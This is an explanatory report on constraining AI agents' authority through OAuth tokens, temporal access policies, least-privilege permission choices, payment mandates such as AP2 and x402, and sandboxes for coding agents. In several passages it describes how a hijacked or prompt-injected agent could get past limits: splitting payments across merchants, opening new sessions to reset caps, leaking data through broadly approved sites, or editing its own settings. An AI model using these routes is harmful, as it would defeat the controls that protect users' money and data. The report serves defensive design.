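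Central management lets a company control which services an employee's agent can reach, but it does not limit the agent's authority to what a task requires. When Supabase (2026), a database company, introduced the feature, it gave each employee's connection the projects and permissions that the employee already had. An agent writing one report for a database administrator could therefore start with the administrator's full powers. The previous arrangement was arguably worse. Supabase's head of security said in Anthropic's announcement that either a user had to be an organisation owner or the company had to give everyone on the team personal access tokens.

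### Agents that work without a user

Some agents run on a schedule with nobody signed in. Developers have usually given such programs a static key, a long-lived password that anyone who copies it can use. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) describes an alternative for programs running on a cloud service, which can certify a program's identity with a signed token. An administrator writes a rule linking that identity to an account with set permissions. When the program needs access, Anthropic's platform checks the token against the rule and issues a short-lived credential. The program has no permanent key to leak, and its actions are recorded under its own account.

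This system controls access to Anthropic's own platform, so it does not narrow what an agent may do in a customer's email or files. Static keys still work, so firms can migrate one program at a time, but they are not required to complete the migration.

*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) proposes a similar method for agents that use outside services. Agent platforms may host many agents for each customer, and the person who creates an agent usually isn't authorised to issue credentials at the services it will use. Firms respond by sharing one credential among all their agents, so a service can't identify which agent took an action. If a firm runs 500 agents that each use the same ten services, registering every agent separately at each service would take 5,000 entries. Under the proposal, an administrator would make ten, one at each service.

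Each entry sets the service's authorization server to trust statements signed by the firm's agent platform, and includes rules that turn an agent's properties into permissions. In Carleton's example, the platform certifies that an agent called "Support Triage Agent" belongs to the support group and has the role of responder. The service might let responders read and answer customer tickets. When someone creates another agent, the platform certifies it in the same way, and the authorization server must accept it the first time it requests access.

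The platform retires an agent by no longer signing statements that certify it. In the draft's example, each statement lasts five minutes. If the service issued tokens lasting an hour, the agent could keep its access for up to 65 minutes after the platform signed the last statement.

Carleton works at Anthropic but says the draft does not represent the company's position or "describe a shipped or committed design". Most sections are placeholders, including the one on security. Anyone who stole a signed statement could use it until it expired, and the draft does not cover agents acting on behalf of a user. The draft shows that agents need not be registered separately, but provides no evidence that services will adopt the method. The administrator must still write the permission rules, and if they are broad, every new agent with the right properties will automatically receive broad authority.

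### Passing authority to another agent

An agent that gives part of its job to a helper agent could share its own token, but the helper would then have all of the first agent's authority. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) say in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that in a well-designed system, authority only shrinks as one party passes it to the next.

OAuth has an extension for this purpose, called token exchange. Suppose a coordinating agent can read and write files for an hour and wants a helper to summarise one document. It sends its token to the authorization server and requests a second token that allows only reading and expires in ten minutes. The new token can record both the user whose authority the helper is using and the helper itself. The permissions should nest:

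helper's scopes ⊆ coordinator's scopes ⊆ user's permissions

The second token is narrower only if the coordinator requests less access or the authorization server's policy requires it. Scopes also can't restrict access further than the smallest scope the service defines. If that scope allows reading every file, the coordinator can't use scopes to give the helper access to just one document.

Because MCP bans passing tokens along, the file store uses its own token to fetch data from a storage company, and that token may open every customer's files. The file store must therefore check whether the user is allowed to see the requested file. If it fails to check, it becomes what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

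Narrow tokens also cannot enforce a shared limit. In Zhou and Zhang's example, two helpers each had permission to buy one item, and the user ended up with two. Preventing this requires a record of purchases that covers both helpers.

### Limits that span several calls

Many authorization systems examine each request by itself. Cedar, a language that Amazon Web Services developed for writing access rules, always returns the same decision for the same request. A Cedar rule that allows transfers below $5,000 will approve three $2,000 transfers, which total $6,000. The system can refuse the third only if it has a record of the first two.

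In the same week as MCP's July revision, AWS released Dogwood, which extends Cedar with rules about earlier calls. A Dogwood rule can cap a running total, limit how often an agent uses a tool, or stop it from contacting outsiders after it has read confidential data. In an example from AWS's *Temporal policies*, an agent may sell shares only if, within the past hour, someone approved a sale of the same stock in the same quantity.

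Such rules can fail when an agent makes several calls at once. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes three $2,000 transfers that arrive together under a $5,000 cap. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when the system checks each request, so all three pass. If it adds up requests, the third brings the total to $6,000, and the system refuses it.

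Keeping a history requires the operator to store events securely, separate different customers' records and decide how long to hold sensitive data. Checks can take longer as the history grows. Developers also lose access to Cedar's tools for proving what a set of rules will allow, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language.

The record can also be too short or too narrow. In AWS's hosted version, each rule can look back at most 24 hours and covers only the current session. The calling software chooses the session number, and each new session restarts the count, so software that opened ten sessions could transfer up to $50,000 under a $5,000 cap. To enforce a firm-wide limit, a company has to keep agents from choosing their own session numbers or enforce the total elsewhere, such as at the payment provider.

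MCP does not keep this record itself. The July revision removed sessions from the protocol, so each request is handled independently. A server that needs to keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping cart, issues an identifier that the client sends back with later calls. But the revision requires each web request to give the tool's name in a standard place, which makes it easier for a checkpoint between agents and services to count calls. Surapani and colleagues, whose review runs to mid-2026, list limits on combined actions among the main unsolved problems in agent authorization. Dogwood addresses part of that problem for agents whose calls all pass through one AWS checkpoint.

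### Tasks with no smallest permission

Least privilege seems to require choosing the smallest permission that suffices for a task. Xu investigated whether a single smallest permission exists, using tables that Microsoft and Google publish for developers. The tables contain 22,305 bindings between permissions and operations in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's workplace services, and 23,852 methods (operations that a program can request, such as listing calendar events) across 517 Google interfaces.

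Xu compares permissions by the operations they allow. If M(s) is the set of operations that permission s allows, then s is no larger than t when

M(s) ⊆ M(t)

Some tasks need several permissions together. Xu calls a set of permissions a grant, and the grant's reach is every operation that at least one of those permissions allows. A grant is sufficient if its reach includes every operation in the task. A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant has a reach that fits strictly inside its own. Two grants can both be minimal if each allows something the other doesn't.

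In Microsoft Graph, for example, an agent that needs to list and create records of the access users have given to applications can use either of two permissions. "Directory.ReadWrite.All" reaches 355 endpoints, the addresses at which a program requests operations, while "DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All" reaches 11. At least one of the 11 is not among the 355, so neither set contains the other and both permissions are minimal. Microsoft gives both a privilege level of 4, the highest on its scale.

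An administrator would probably still prefer the permission that reaches 11 endpoints, so the lack of a unique minimum does not always make the decision hard. Reading information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, involves a more difficult choice:

| Sufficient permission | Methods allowed | Methods that change something | Services reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| bigquery | 286 | 144 | 10 |
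| cloud-platform.read-only | 565 | 61 | 27 |

The first permission would let a hijacked agent do more damage to data, while the second would let it see more. Xu inferred which methods change something mainly from the type of web request they use, which may explain why a "read-only" permission appears to include 61 methods that make changes. Xu compared the grants by operations allowed, changes allowed, services reached and access to administrative functions. Two of these measures gave conflicting results for 28.7% of such pairs at Google. In Microsoft's two main modes, the figure was 23.4% for agents acting on behalf of a signed-in work user and 15.7% for programs acting on their own.

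Xu generated tasks by grouping related operations in the tables. Depending on the mode, 29.8% to 33.3% of the Microsoft tasks had no unique smallest grant, though the 33.3% figure comes from only 24 tasks. The rate was 3.2% among 2,822 Google tasks built from complete resources, such as all the operations on one type of record. Xu attributes the difference to Google's finer-grained permissions, which suggests that the design of a service's permission list strongly affects how precisely anyone can limit an agent.

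Privilege ratings often fail to distinguish between competing grants. Microsoft's four-level scale gave equal ratings to 67.4% of competing pairs in one main mode and 74.4% in the other. It did the same for about 61% of pairs in which one grant clearly contained the other, so much of the problem is that the scale is coarse. An agent could score perfectly on an over-privilege test based on such ratings and still hold far more authority than necessary. In 27.5% of the distinct sets of competing grants for signed-in work users, the widest grant reached more than ten times as many endpoints as the narrowest.

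Xu then asked six leading AI models from different companies to choose among sufficient grants. In the first experiment, every grant was minimal. When the models saw only the permissions' names, they chose the grant allowing the fewest operations 54.6% of the time and the one allowing the most 20.6% of the time. When Xu also showed how many operations each grant allowed, the models chose the narrowest 79.9% of the time. Three models did so almost always, and the other three in 53.1–76.5% of decisions.

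The second experiment mixed minimal grants with larger ones and told the models to choose the option that added the least authority. Across 1,708 decisions, they chose a minimal grant 99.0% of the time, but the narrowest available only 74.1%. In 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good as the chosen one on all four measures and better on at least one. The models were good at avoiding obviously excessive permissions but much less reliable at choosing among the rest. They chose from a prepared list, whereas a deployed agent has to write its own request and can make other mistakes, such as asking for too little.

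Showing the number of operations takes little effort and improved the models' choices by 25 percentage points, so agent software could reasonably do it by default. Xu also recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves access. That would make each prompt longer, which is a burden if people must read many of them. A firm could avoid most of this burden by deciding once whether it prefers fewer changes or a narrower reach, and letting software apply the rule. Services could remove many of the dilemmas by adding permissions between their broad and narrow ones.

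Xu's tasks come from the structure of the tables, not from the work of deployed agents, so the study does not show how often agents face these choices. Permission tables and protocol specifications show which limits a service can enforce and what each party must set up first, but not which permissions firms grant. Even when a service divides its scopes finely, most of its customers may still approve the broadest one.

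## Spending limits in agent payments

OAuth scopes control which operations an agent may request, but they rarely limit how much money it may spend, so that limit usually has to come from the payment system. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* says that today's payment systems assume a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. The click shows that the customer saw and agreed to the goods and the price. If a payment looks suspicious, the bank can ask the cardholder to confirm it.

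When an agent makes a purchase on its own, no person sees the price before the payment goes through. The bank cannot tell whether the user wanted the order, the agent misread the request, or an attacker planted an instruction on a web page. An agent with the card number can also spend up to the card's limit, which may be thousands of dollars.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) replaces the buyer's click to purchase with signed mandates. Google introduced it in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 firms, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The current version, 0.2, uses a checkout mandate for what the agent may buy and a payment mandate for how it may pay. Its designers consider prompt injection infeasible to prevent, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. Ordinary code must check the mandates, even where a merchant or wallet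 uses a language model for other work.

### A purchase while the user is away

Suppose a user wants a pair of shoes if the price falls below $100. Based on AP2's *Flow Examples*, the purchase would go as follows:

1. The agent drafts the conditions, such as the shoes, the permitted shops and the maximum price. A screen that no language model controls, called the trusted surface, shows them to the user, who approves them with a fingerprint or similar check.
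2. The trusted surface signs an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate. Both name the agent's cryptographic key, so no other agent can use them. The user can now leave.
3. When the price drops, the agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a record of its contents and price.
4. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Both contain a digital fingerprint of the merchant's record, which prevents anyone from using them for a different cart.
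5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, such as the user's digital wallet. The wallet checks the payment against the user's conditions and releases a payment token for this purchase.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the merchant, which checks the cart against the user's conditions. The merchant's payment processor checks the payment mandates before taking the money.
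7. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

If the user is present, the agent shows them the finished cart and they approve the closed mandates directly. An ordinary online checkout can often do the same job, so AP2 adds most when the user is away. If a merchant cannot tell whether a cart meets the conditions, it can return an error that brings the user back to decide. Any party that doesn't recognise a type of condition must treat the check as failed.

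The merchant and wallet also need a reason to trust the user's signature. An outside issuer can vouch for it with a credential that works across many agents. Alternatively, the company that provides the agent can sign on the user's behalf, but then every merchant and wallet must decide whether to trust that company. The company must also prevent the agent from accessing its signing key, since an agent with the key could sign its own mandates.

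In a dispute, the mandates and receipts show what the user approved, what the merchant offered and what the agent bought. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets rules for verifying these records but does not specify how long each party must keep them, how others can retrieve them or how a card network should reach its decision.

### Keeping a running total

AP2's Payment Mandate has separate conditions for the size of one payment, the total budget and how often the agent may reuse the mandate. Suppose a user wants to limit an agent to $100 per purchase and $300 a week. The budget condition does not reset weekly, so the user could sign a mandate with a $300 budget that expires after seven days, then sign another the following week.

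The agent falls for fake reviews and spends $90 on headphones that break within a day. The payment is within both limits, so it goes through. A list of acceptable products could have prevented the purchase, but the user would have had to do part of the shopping to write one.

A hijacked agent could do more damage by spending $100 at each of ten merchants. If each merchant checks only the per-purchase limit, all ten payments pass and the user loses $1,000. No merchant can see the other nine payments. To enforce the weekly limit, one party must keep a record of every payment and approve a new one only if:

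amount requested + total already approved ≤ $300

A wallet that keeps this total would accept three $100 payments and refuse the fourth. The attacker could still take $300, but adding more merchants would not increase the loss.

AP2 requires whoever checks the budget to add each amount to the total after approving it. The wallet must also handle simultaneous requests one at a time, to avoid the problem AWS's Dogwood rules can have with transfers that arrive together. AP2 tells agents not to sign overlapping purchases under one mandate, but a hijacked agent may disobey. Its documentation suggests placing the agent's signing key behind program code that checks for overlaps. Wallets and card networks may also reject overlapping purchases, but AP2 does not require them to.

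Even a wallet that enforces limits correctly may have records of only part of the spending. If the mandate allows two cards held in different wallets, each wallet could approve $300 without a record of the other's payments. EMVCo, the card industry's technical standards body, has drafted a possible solution called "Intent Services". According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*, it would let authorised companies register and retrieve a user's instructions, including cumulative limits, before, during and after a transaction.

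Repeating limits can also authorise more than users realise. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026), a study of agent payments from crypto wallets, points out that a daily allowance lasting seven days authorises seven times the daily amount. By the same arithmetic, a limit of $300 a week authorises $15,600 over a year.

*ActWithin* (2026) notes that AP2's item condition cannot divide one open checkout mandate among several checkouts. A user therefore can't approve ten groceries once and let the agent buy each from the cheapest shop. They could sign a separate mandate for each item. They could also drop the item list and limit only the shops and the amount spent, but that would give the agent more freedom than the task needs.

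### Where other payment systems enforce the limit

Mastercard's Agent Pay registers and authenticates agents before they transact on its network, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*. Mastercard wants agents to pay with tokenized versions of the cards consumers choose, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026). A token replaces the card number, so the agent never needs the number.

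Mastercard's Agent Pay identifies the agent, and Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, adds proof of what the user allowed. The card issuer signs a credential linking the user to a card, the user signs the limits, and the agent adds the details of the final purchase. Issuers, networks and merchants can then check the purchase against the limits. Visa describes its own schemes, the Trusted Agent Protocol and Visa Intelligent Commerce, as extending the card system's existing authorization and fraud controls to purchases that an agent starts.

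In 2026, Google and Mastercard contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group that developed passkeys. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says that AP2 standardises how users delegate authority and how companies communicate it, while Verifiable Intent standardises the evidence of that authority. A shared standard could save merchants from supporting a different format for each payment company. The transfer makes wide adoption more likely but doesn't show that it has happened, since FIDO's working groups are still developing the standards.

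x402 serves much smaller purchases, such as a single query to a database. An agent requests the data, and the seller's server replies with a price. The agent signs a payment in stablecoins, digital tokens that track the value of a currency, and repeats the request. A company called a facilitator then submits the payment to a blockchain, a shared public ledger. As Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, observes, no person reviews the payment between the agent's signature and the transfer.

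The blockchain enforces only what the signed payment contains, which may leave out limits the user intended. *Signed but Unbound* (2026) tested several kinds of wallet signature in 31,800 trials. When a signature left out a limit from the user's mandate, enforcement depended on whoever held the signature, such as the agent's software, the merchant's server or the facilitator. A mandate that specifies a merchant and a dollar amount is also hard to compare with a blockchain payment, which specifies a numerical address and a quantity of tokens. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* recommends that permissions for agents restrict the amount, the recipient and the period. They should also allow only direct transfers, because an agent that can authorise someone else to withdraw money could bypass the recipient restriction.

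| System | Limit on one payment | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Wallet, card network or payment processor checks the signed conditions | Wallet or another checker must record earlier payments |
| Card networks' schemes | Issuer or network can check before approving the payment | Issuer can record spending on its card; EMVCo proposes a shared record |
| x402 | Blockchain transfers only the amount the agent signed | Agent's software, unless the wallet enforces its own allowance |

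The simplest way to cap an agent's spending through x402 is to put only the amount it may spend, such as $300, in its wallet. This requires no cooperation from sellers, but the money has to sit in the wallet until the agent spends it.

Running totals matter most for tiny payments. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) describes one wallet that made 13.2 million payments to a single address in 52 days, at about 0.7 cents each, or roughly $92,000 in total. Even a one-dollar limit per purchase would not have stopped any of them.

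### What mandates cost and who pays for mistakes

A weekly mandate may take the user less effort than separate approvals. At the wage in the earlier cost example, half a minute of attention costs 25 cents. Ten half-minute approvals a week would cost $2.50, compared with 25 cents for a weekly mandate that takes half a minute to approve. The saving shrinks if the user often has to change the conditions.

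Approving each payment makes even less sense for x402. Visa and Artemis, a data company, counted 109.6 million payments totaling $15.0 million up to April 2026, excluding test payments and transfers made to inflate activity. The average was about 14 cents, less than the value of the time needed to approve a payment. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* reports that approval steps in wallets still prevent agents from making such payments alone. A spending cap approved once would avoid these repeated approvals, provided that the wallet enforces it.

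To use AP2, a merchant must let agents browse its catalogue and create carts, then sign the carts, check checkout mandates and issue signed receipts. Its payment processor can check the mandates instead. AP2 can run inside the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP, 2026), a standard for online orders, but UCP activates mandates only when both the merchant and the agent's platform support them. Otherwise, the agent may have to send the user to an ordinary checkout.

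When AP2 launched, PYMNTS suggested that merchants would adopt it if it reduced fraud or increased sales, but might wait if it only added steps. Card tokens are easier for merchants to adopt. According to the Legal Context Protocol project, Mastercard's scheme works through standard card payment fields without new code. A merchant could therefore accept the token without checking a mandate, leaving the issuer or network to enforce the limit.

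AP2 gives card networks evidence about a mistake, but the networks still decide who is responsible. A payment above the signed limit, such as the earlier $2,000 order under a $20 limit, is easier to judge. The $90 headphones are harder because the mandate shows that the user authorised a purchase of that size, which could weaken their claim for a refund even though the agent chose badly.

Visa notes that an agent's mistake might be the responsibility of the user, the company running the agent, the model's developer or the merchant, and that card dispute rules assume purchases at human speed. With an ordinary x402 payment, the money goes straight to the seller, so the buyer usually depends on the seller for a refund. Some merchants use a contract that can hold or return money. In August, one such contract recorded 70 refunds against 168,413 completed payments, according to Bitquery. The low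 rate may mean that buyers were satisfied or that few of them noticed or challenged errors.

### Whether a cap makes people willing to delegate

Spending limits alone would probably not persuade most consumers to let agents pay. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* reports that three-quarters of online adults surveyed in the US, the UK and Canada in April were uncomfortable with an agent completing a purchase and paying autonomously, "even if they could set spending limits and rules in advance". They worried about errors and liability, the agent's judgement, data security, and losing control. A cap reduces how much money an error can lose but does little about the other concerns.

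In a September 2025 survey of Canadians, Visa's *The rise of agentic AI* found that 34% would be more open to agents if a person reviewed transactions over a certain amount, and 29% if they had a button to stop all AI activity. Another Visa survey, reported by Chain Store Age, found 38% comfortable with AI completing a purchase and 27% comfortable with it spending autonomously without limits. The difference could reflect the value people place on limits, but only the second question specified that the AI would act alone. Six in ten would not let AI spend any amount without approval.

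Even people willing to let AI make purchases want low spending limits. YouGov, working with Visa, surveyed 1,000 Americans and found that 42% were likely to let AI make purchases for them. Of this group, 81% would not allow it to spend more than $100 without authorisation, and 48% would not allow more than $25. Two-thirds said they would use a safeguard that sent larger transactions to a person, which fits an arrangement where the agent makes small purchases alone.

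Results from other surveys vary widely. Blockport's *74% Trust AI to Shop, 9% Allow Fully Autonomous Purchases* reports on an Accenture survey of 25,590 people in 16 countries, in which 9% would allow autonomous purchases. A survey by the marketing agency Croud found that 69% of Americans would let AI buy something without their approval of the individual transaction, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). Differences in the questions may explain part of the gap, since someone might let AI reorder soap but not choose a laptop.

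All these surveys measure what people say they would do, and Visa, which commissioned some of them, hopes to profit from agent payments. A better test would give two similar groups the same agent, with a spending cap for only one group, and compare how much they delegate.

### How much agents spend

Agents account for a small part of card payments, though the networks publish few figures. Hobart-Williams (2026) reported in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* that Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year but did not disclose how many came from agents. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, expected agent payments to remain "very small" relative to its whole business in 2027. In July, Mastercard cited a research estimate that agents mediated 0.4% of global e-commerce transactions and 0.2% of their value. These figures may include purchases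 that a person approved at the end.

Blockchains make x402 payments public, but anyone can write an ordinary script that produces the same record as an AI agent. People also test their own services or pay themselves to make a service look busy. Counts therefore vary enormously:

| Count | Payments included | Value before screening | Value after screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa and Artemis | x402 from May 2025 to April 2026 | Higher, not given in Visa's summary | $15.0 million |
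| Hodge | Known x402 facilitators on three blockchains, May 2025 to September 2026 | $52.7 million | $25.6 million |
| Bitquery | All payments using the same type of signature on five blockchains, August 2026 | $2.59 billion | $317 million without one large contract |

Bitquery's total is high because it includes payments from other services that use the same kind of signature as x402. One contract that moves money between blockchains, unrelated to agents, accounted for 88% of the value. Even among payments that looked like agent purchases, two repetitive patterns accounted for 83%. That left about 2.2 million payments a month, spread across thousands of buyers and sellers.

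Hodge, writing for the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, excluded self-payments, bulk transfers from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. This removed about half of the value. Hodge then looked for signs of an agent, such as small payments that varied in price, and judged that between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining value, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over 16 months, appeared to come from agents. The true amount could be higher, because an agent that repeatedly bought one service at a fixed price would count as a script.

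Artificial activity may be declining. Four Pillars (2026) cites an Artemis estimate that it fell from around 90% of x402 transactions in the early days to somewhere in the 20s. But genuine use remains concentrated, with about 4,000 wallets producing some 90% of adjusted spending, according to The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M*. These records don't include the limits each user set, so they cannot show whether agents with enforced caps lose less money or attract more business than agents without them.

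## Sandboxed execution and the interruptions it removes

Tokens and mandates limit what an agent can do through other organisations' services, but not the commands it runs on the user's own computer, where coding agents do much of their work. A sandbox limits what those commands can do, and it can replace many of the approval prompts that interrupt the user.

### Files, network addresses and credentials

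Before a sandboxed command starts, the agent's software gives the operating system rules about which files the command may read and change. Claude Code uses Seatbelt, which is built into macOS, and a program called bubblewrap on Linux. According to Anthropic, sandboxed commands can by default change files only in the project folder and a temporary folder. The agent's own settings stay protected even inside the project folder, because a command that could edit them might give itself more access.

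A sandboxed command also can't connect to the network directly. It sends requests through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes on traffic to approved sites. Claude Code's list of approved sites starts empty, and in manual mode it prompts the user when a command first needs a new site. The proxy normally checks only the site's name, since it can't read encrypted traffic. Anthropic therefore warns that approving a site as broad as github.com could let private files leak.

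An agent often needs to use a password or token but rarely needs to read it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how the cloud version of Claude Code sends changes to GitHub, a site that stores code. The sandbox holds only a limited credential, which a separate proxy checks. The proxy also confirms that the changes are going to the permitted branch, a separate line of work within the project, then attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request. A hijacked agent could still send bad code to that branch, but it could not copy the token and use it elsewhere.

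On a user's own computer, Claude Code can give commands a placeholder instead of the real secret, and the proxy swaps in the real value on requests to sites the user has chosen. The user has to list each secret and turn on an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic. Any secret the user doesn't list remains readable. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it installs software and removes them before the agent starts. The agent never has access to them, but it also can't use any service that requires them.

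### Why one limit is not enough

Anthropic concludes that a sandbox must restrict both file and network access. If it restricted only files, a hijacked agent could send out anything it was still allowed to read, such as the keys a developer uses to log in to other machines, and if it restricted only the network, the agent could change system files to regain network access. A team at NVIDIA that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses lists network controls and a ban on writing outside the project folder as mandatory.

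The network limit matters especially because, by default, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can read most of the computer and Cursor's agent can read files outside the project without approval. A user who approves another site may therefore expose far more than the project's code.

Some tasks need both private data and the internet. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) proposes dividing such a task into stages, each in its own sandbox. In the shop, one stage could analyse customer orders with no network access and pass a summary to another stage that can go online but can't open the orders. The sandboxes don't check the summary, so it could still contain a customer's details.

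### How much isolation slows an agent down

The main types of isolation differ in whether the agent shares the computer's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls files, memory and hardware. An operating-system sandbox restricts a program, and a container also gives it separate files and a separate network connection, but both use the shared kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a kernel flaw therefore affects every container on the machine. gVisor reduces this risk by placing a substitute kernel between the container and the real one. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly.

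| Isolation | Kernel | Start-up time | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox (Sandlock) | Shared | About 5 ms added | No measurable slowdown in a database test |
| Container (Docker) | Shared | About 260 ms | About 24% less work per second in the same test |
| Container with gVisor | Substitute kernel in between | About 200 ms | 2–5 ms per new connection; 20–40% more overhead on sequential file reads |
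| MicroVM (Firecracker) | Separate | About 100 ms to a few hundred | No comparable figure |

Wang and Zheng measured Docker and their own system, Sandlock, on one workstation. Their start-up times for gVisor and Firecracker are rough estimates, and the upper figure for Firecracker comes from *Tracekit Box*. The runtime overhead for gVisor comes from *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a system for healthcare agents. The rows are therefore only roughly comparable. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never test isolation designs against each other on a shared benchmark.

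Even the slower options add little time to a typical job. If the shop's agent started a new Docker container for each of a hundred commands, a 50-minute job would take about 26 seconds longer, an increase of less than 1%. The developer takes about that long to answer one approval prompt. The agent could also keep one container or microVM for the whole job, so that it waits for only one start-up. *Caging the Agents* makes a similar comparison for gVisor, which adds a few milliseconds per connection, a negligible delay beside the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds a model takes to respond.

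Memory and compatibility can matter more than speed on a laptop. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland explain in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* why Cursor chose Seatbelt for Macs. They say containers would have limited the agent to Linux programs, and virtual machines took too long to start and used too much memory, but they give no figures. Wang and Zheng still recommend a microVM where potentially hostile customers share a machine, since a flaw in a shared kernel could expose one customer to another.

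### What the 84% figure measures

In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84% in internal use. With the same reduction, the shop's developer would answer 16 prompts instead of 100. That would take 8 minutes instead of 50, and the whole job would take 58 minutes instead of 100. But if the agent were ten times as fast, those 8 minutes would be more than half of the total.

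The figure is Anthropic's count of prompts among its own staff. Anthropic did not say how many people it covered, over what period, or what kinds of work they did. It also did not compare how much harm agents caused or how much work they finished with and without the sandbox. Anthropic bases its claim that the reduction was safe on how the sandbox works, not on a measured fall in accidents. The time saved is uncertain because users may have been approving many of the removed prompts almost without looking.

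Betts and colleagues report a smaller effect at Cursor, where sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Cursor may have had fewer interruptions to remove, since its users could already list commands to run without approval. Cursor says in *Agent Sandboxing* that some of these lists had become too broad, and that it built the sandbox partly to replace them. Where a list was too broad, a sandbox could improve safety without removing many prompts. The companies also counted different things, so the gap between 84% and 40% is weak evidence of which sandbox is better.

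A sandbox can also make an agent less productive if the agent isn't told the rules. In Cursor's early tests, agents kept retrying a blocked command without asking for more access. Betts and colleagues added to the error messages the rule that had blocked the command and, in some cases, a suggestion to request permission. They report that agents then recovered much better and that scores on Cursor's internal benchmark rose significantly, again without figures. Some of the productivity lost to limits therefore comes from poor error messages, which a developer can fix once for every user.

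### Keeping a sandbox usable

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published five months after the company reported the 84% reduction, calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance". Someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host (the user's computer outside the sandbox) breaks the isolation.

Anthropic lists many tools that need special treatment in Claude Code's sandbox. Docker doesn't work inside it, and on Macs the command-line programs for GitHub and Google Cloud may fail to make secure connections. Most database programs don't use the proxy, so they can't connect even to an approved address.

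The last problem would affect the shop, because a realistic test of the checkout program needs a database. The developer could let the test script run outside the sandbox and approve each run, but this would bring back the prompts and the risk that the sandbox was meant to remove. The script would have the developer's full access, and because the agent can edit files in the project folder, the developer would need to read the script before each approval. If a tool needs only one more folder or site, the developer can add that to the list and keep the tool confined.

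Even a correct list of allowed sites may not prevent approval prompts. In a bug report on Cursor's forum, *Auto-Run network access sandbox.json + Defaults seems to not be working*, a user said Cursor asked them to approve connections to sites on the list. Cursor's staff reproduced the problem. The agent had requested general network access without knowing which sites were on the list, and Cursor treated that request as exceeding the user's settings.

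For *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 80 people about such difficulties, and 68 of them used coding agents. Among the 33 who had used a sandbox, eight had trouble with network connections, eight disliked having to set up their tools and logins again, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the sandbox. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulty. Prasakis recruited people through professional contacts, a start-up community and a university course, and treats the results as anecdotal.

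Better products can remove some of this work. Prasakis built a microVM sandbox, SideKernel, and compared it with four others on 23 features, such as keeping installed software between sessions, that relate to the survey's complaints. SideKernel and Docker's free product, Docker Sandboxes, each had 19 of the features, while the other three had 12. Prasakis chose the features and ran the tests, and a product can have a feature that is hard to use. But the two highest-scoring products both come with an agent installed and keep the user's credentials outside the sandbox, so convenience and confinement can improve together.

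### Tools that run outside the boundary

Claude Code's built-in sandbox confines only shell commands. The agent's own tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages run outside the sandbox. MCP servers on the user's computer also run outside it, with the user's full access.

If the shop's developer uses the sandbox settings to stop commands from reading the customer records, the agent's file-reading tool can still open them, because it follows separate permission rules. A permission rule against reading the folder that holds the records would block both the tool and the commands, since Claude Code adds such rules to the sandbox. It would not stop a local MCP server that connects to the customer database with its own saved key. A user who sees that the sandbox is on could easily assume it covers all three.

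To close the gap, the developer can run the whole agent inside a container, a virtual machine or a separate program that Anthropic provides. Anthropic says the built-in sandbox is not enough for fully unattended work. The wider boundary takes more setup. With Anthropic's program, for example, the developer must give the agent access to its own settings folders and to the addresses it uses to sign in and reach the model. An MCP server on another company's computers is still outside this boundary. The sandbox can block the connection, but once the developer allows it, only the agent's token scopes and the service's own rules limit what the agent can do there.

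### Which agents start in a sandbox

A sandbox reduces risk for most users only if it is on when they first open the product. The main coding agents differ on this:

| Agent | Is the sandbox on by default? | Default limits inside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | Changes files in the project and temporary folders; needs approval for new sites |
| Codex, on the user's computer | Yes | Changes files in the project and temporary folders; network off |
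| Zed | Yes, since version 1.14 | Changes files only in the project folder; network off |
| Cursor, in Auto-review mode | Yes, for terminal commands that can run in it | Changes files in the project and temporary folders; network off |

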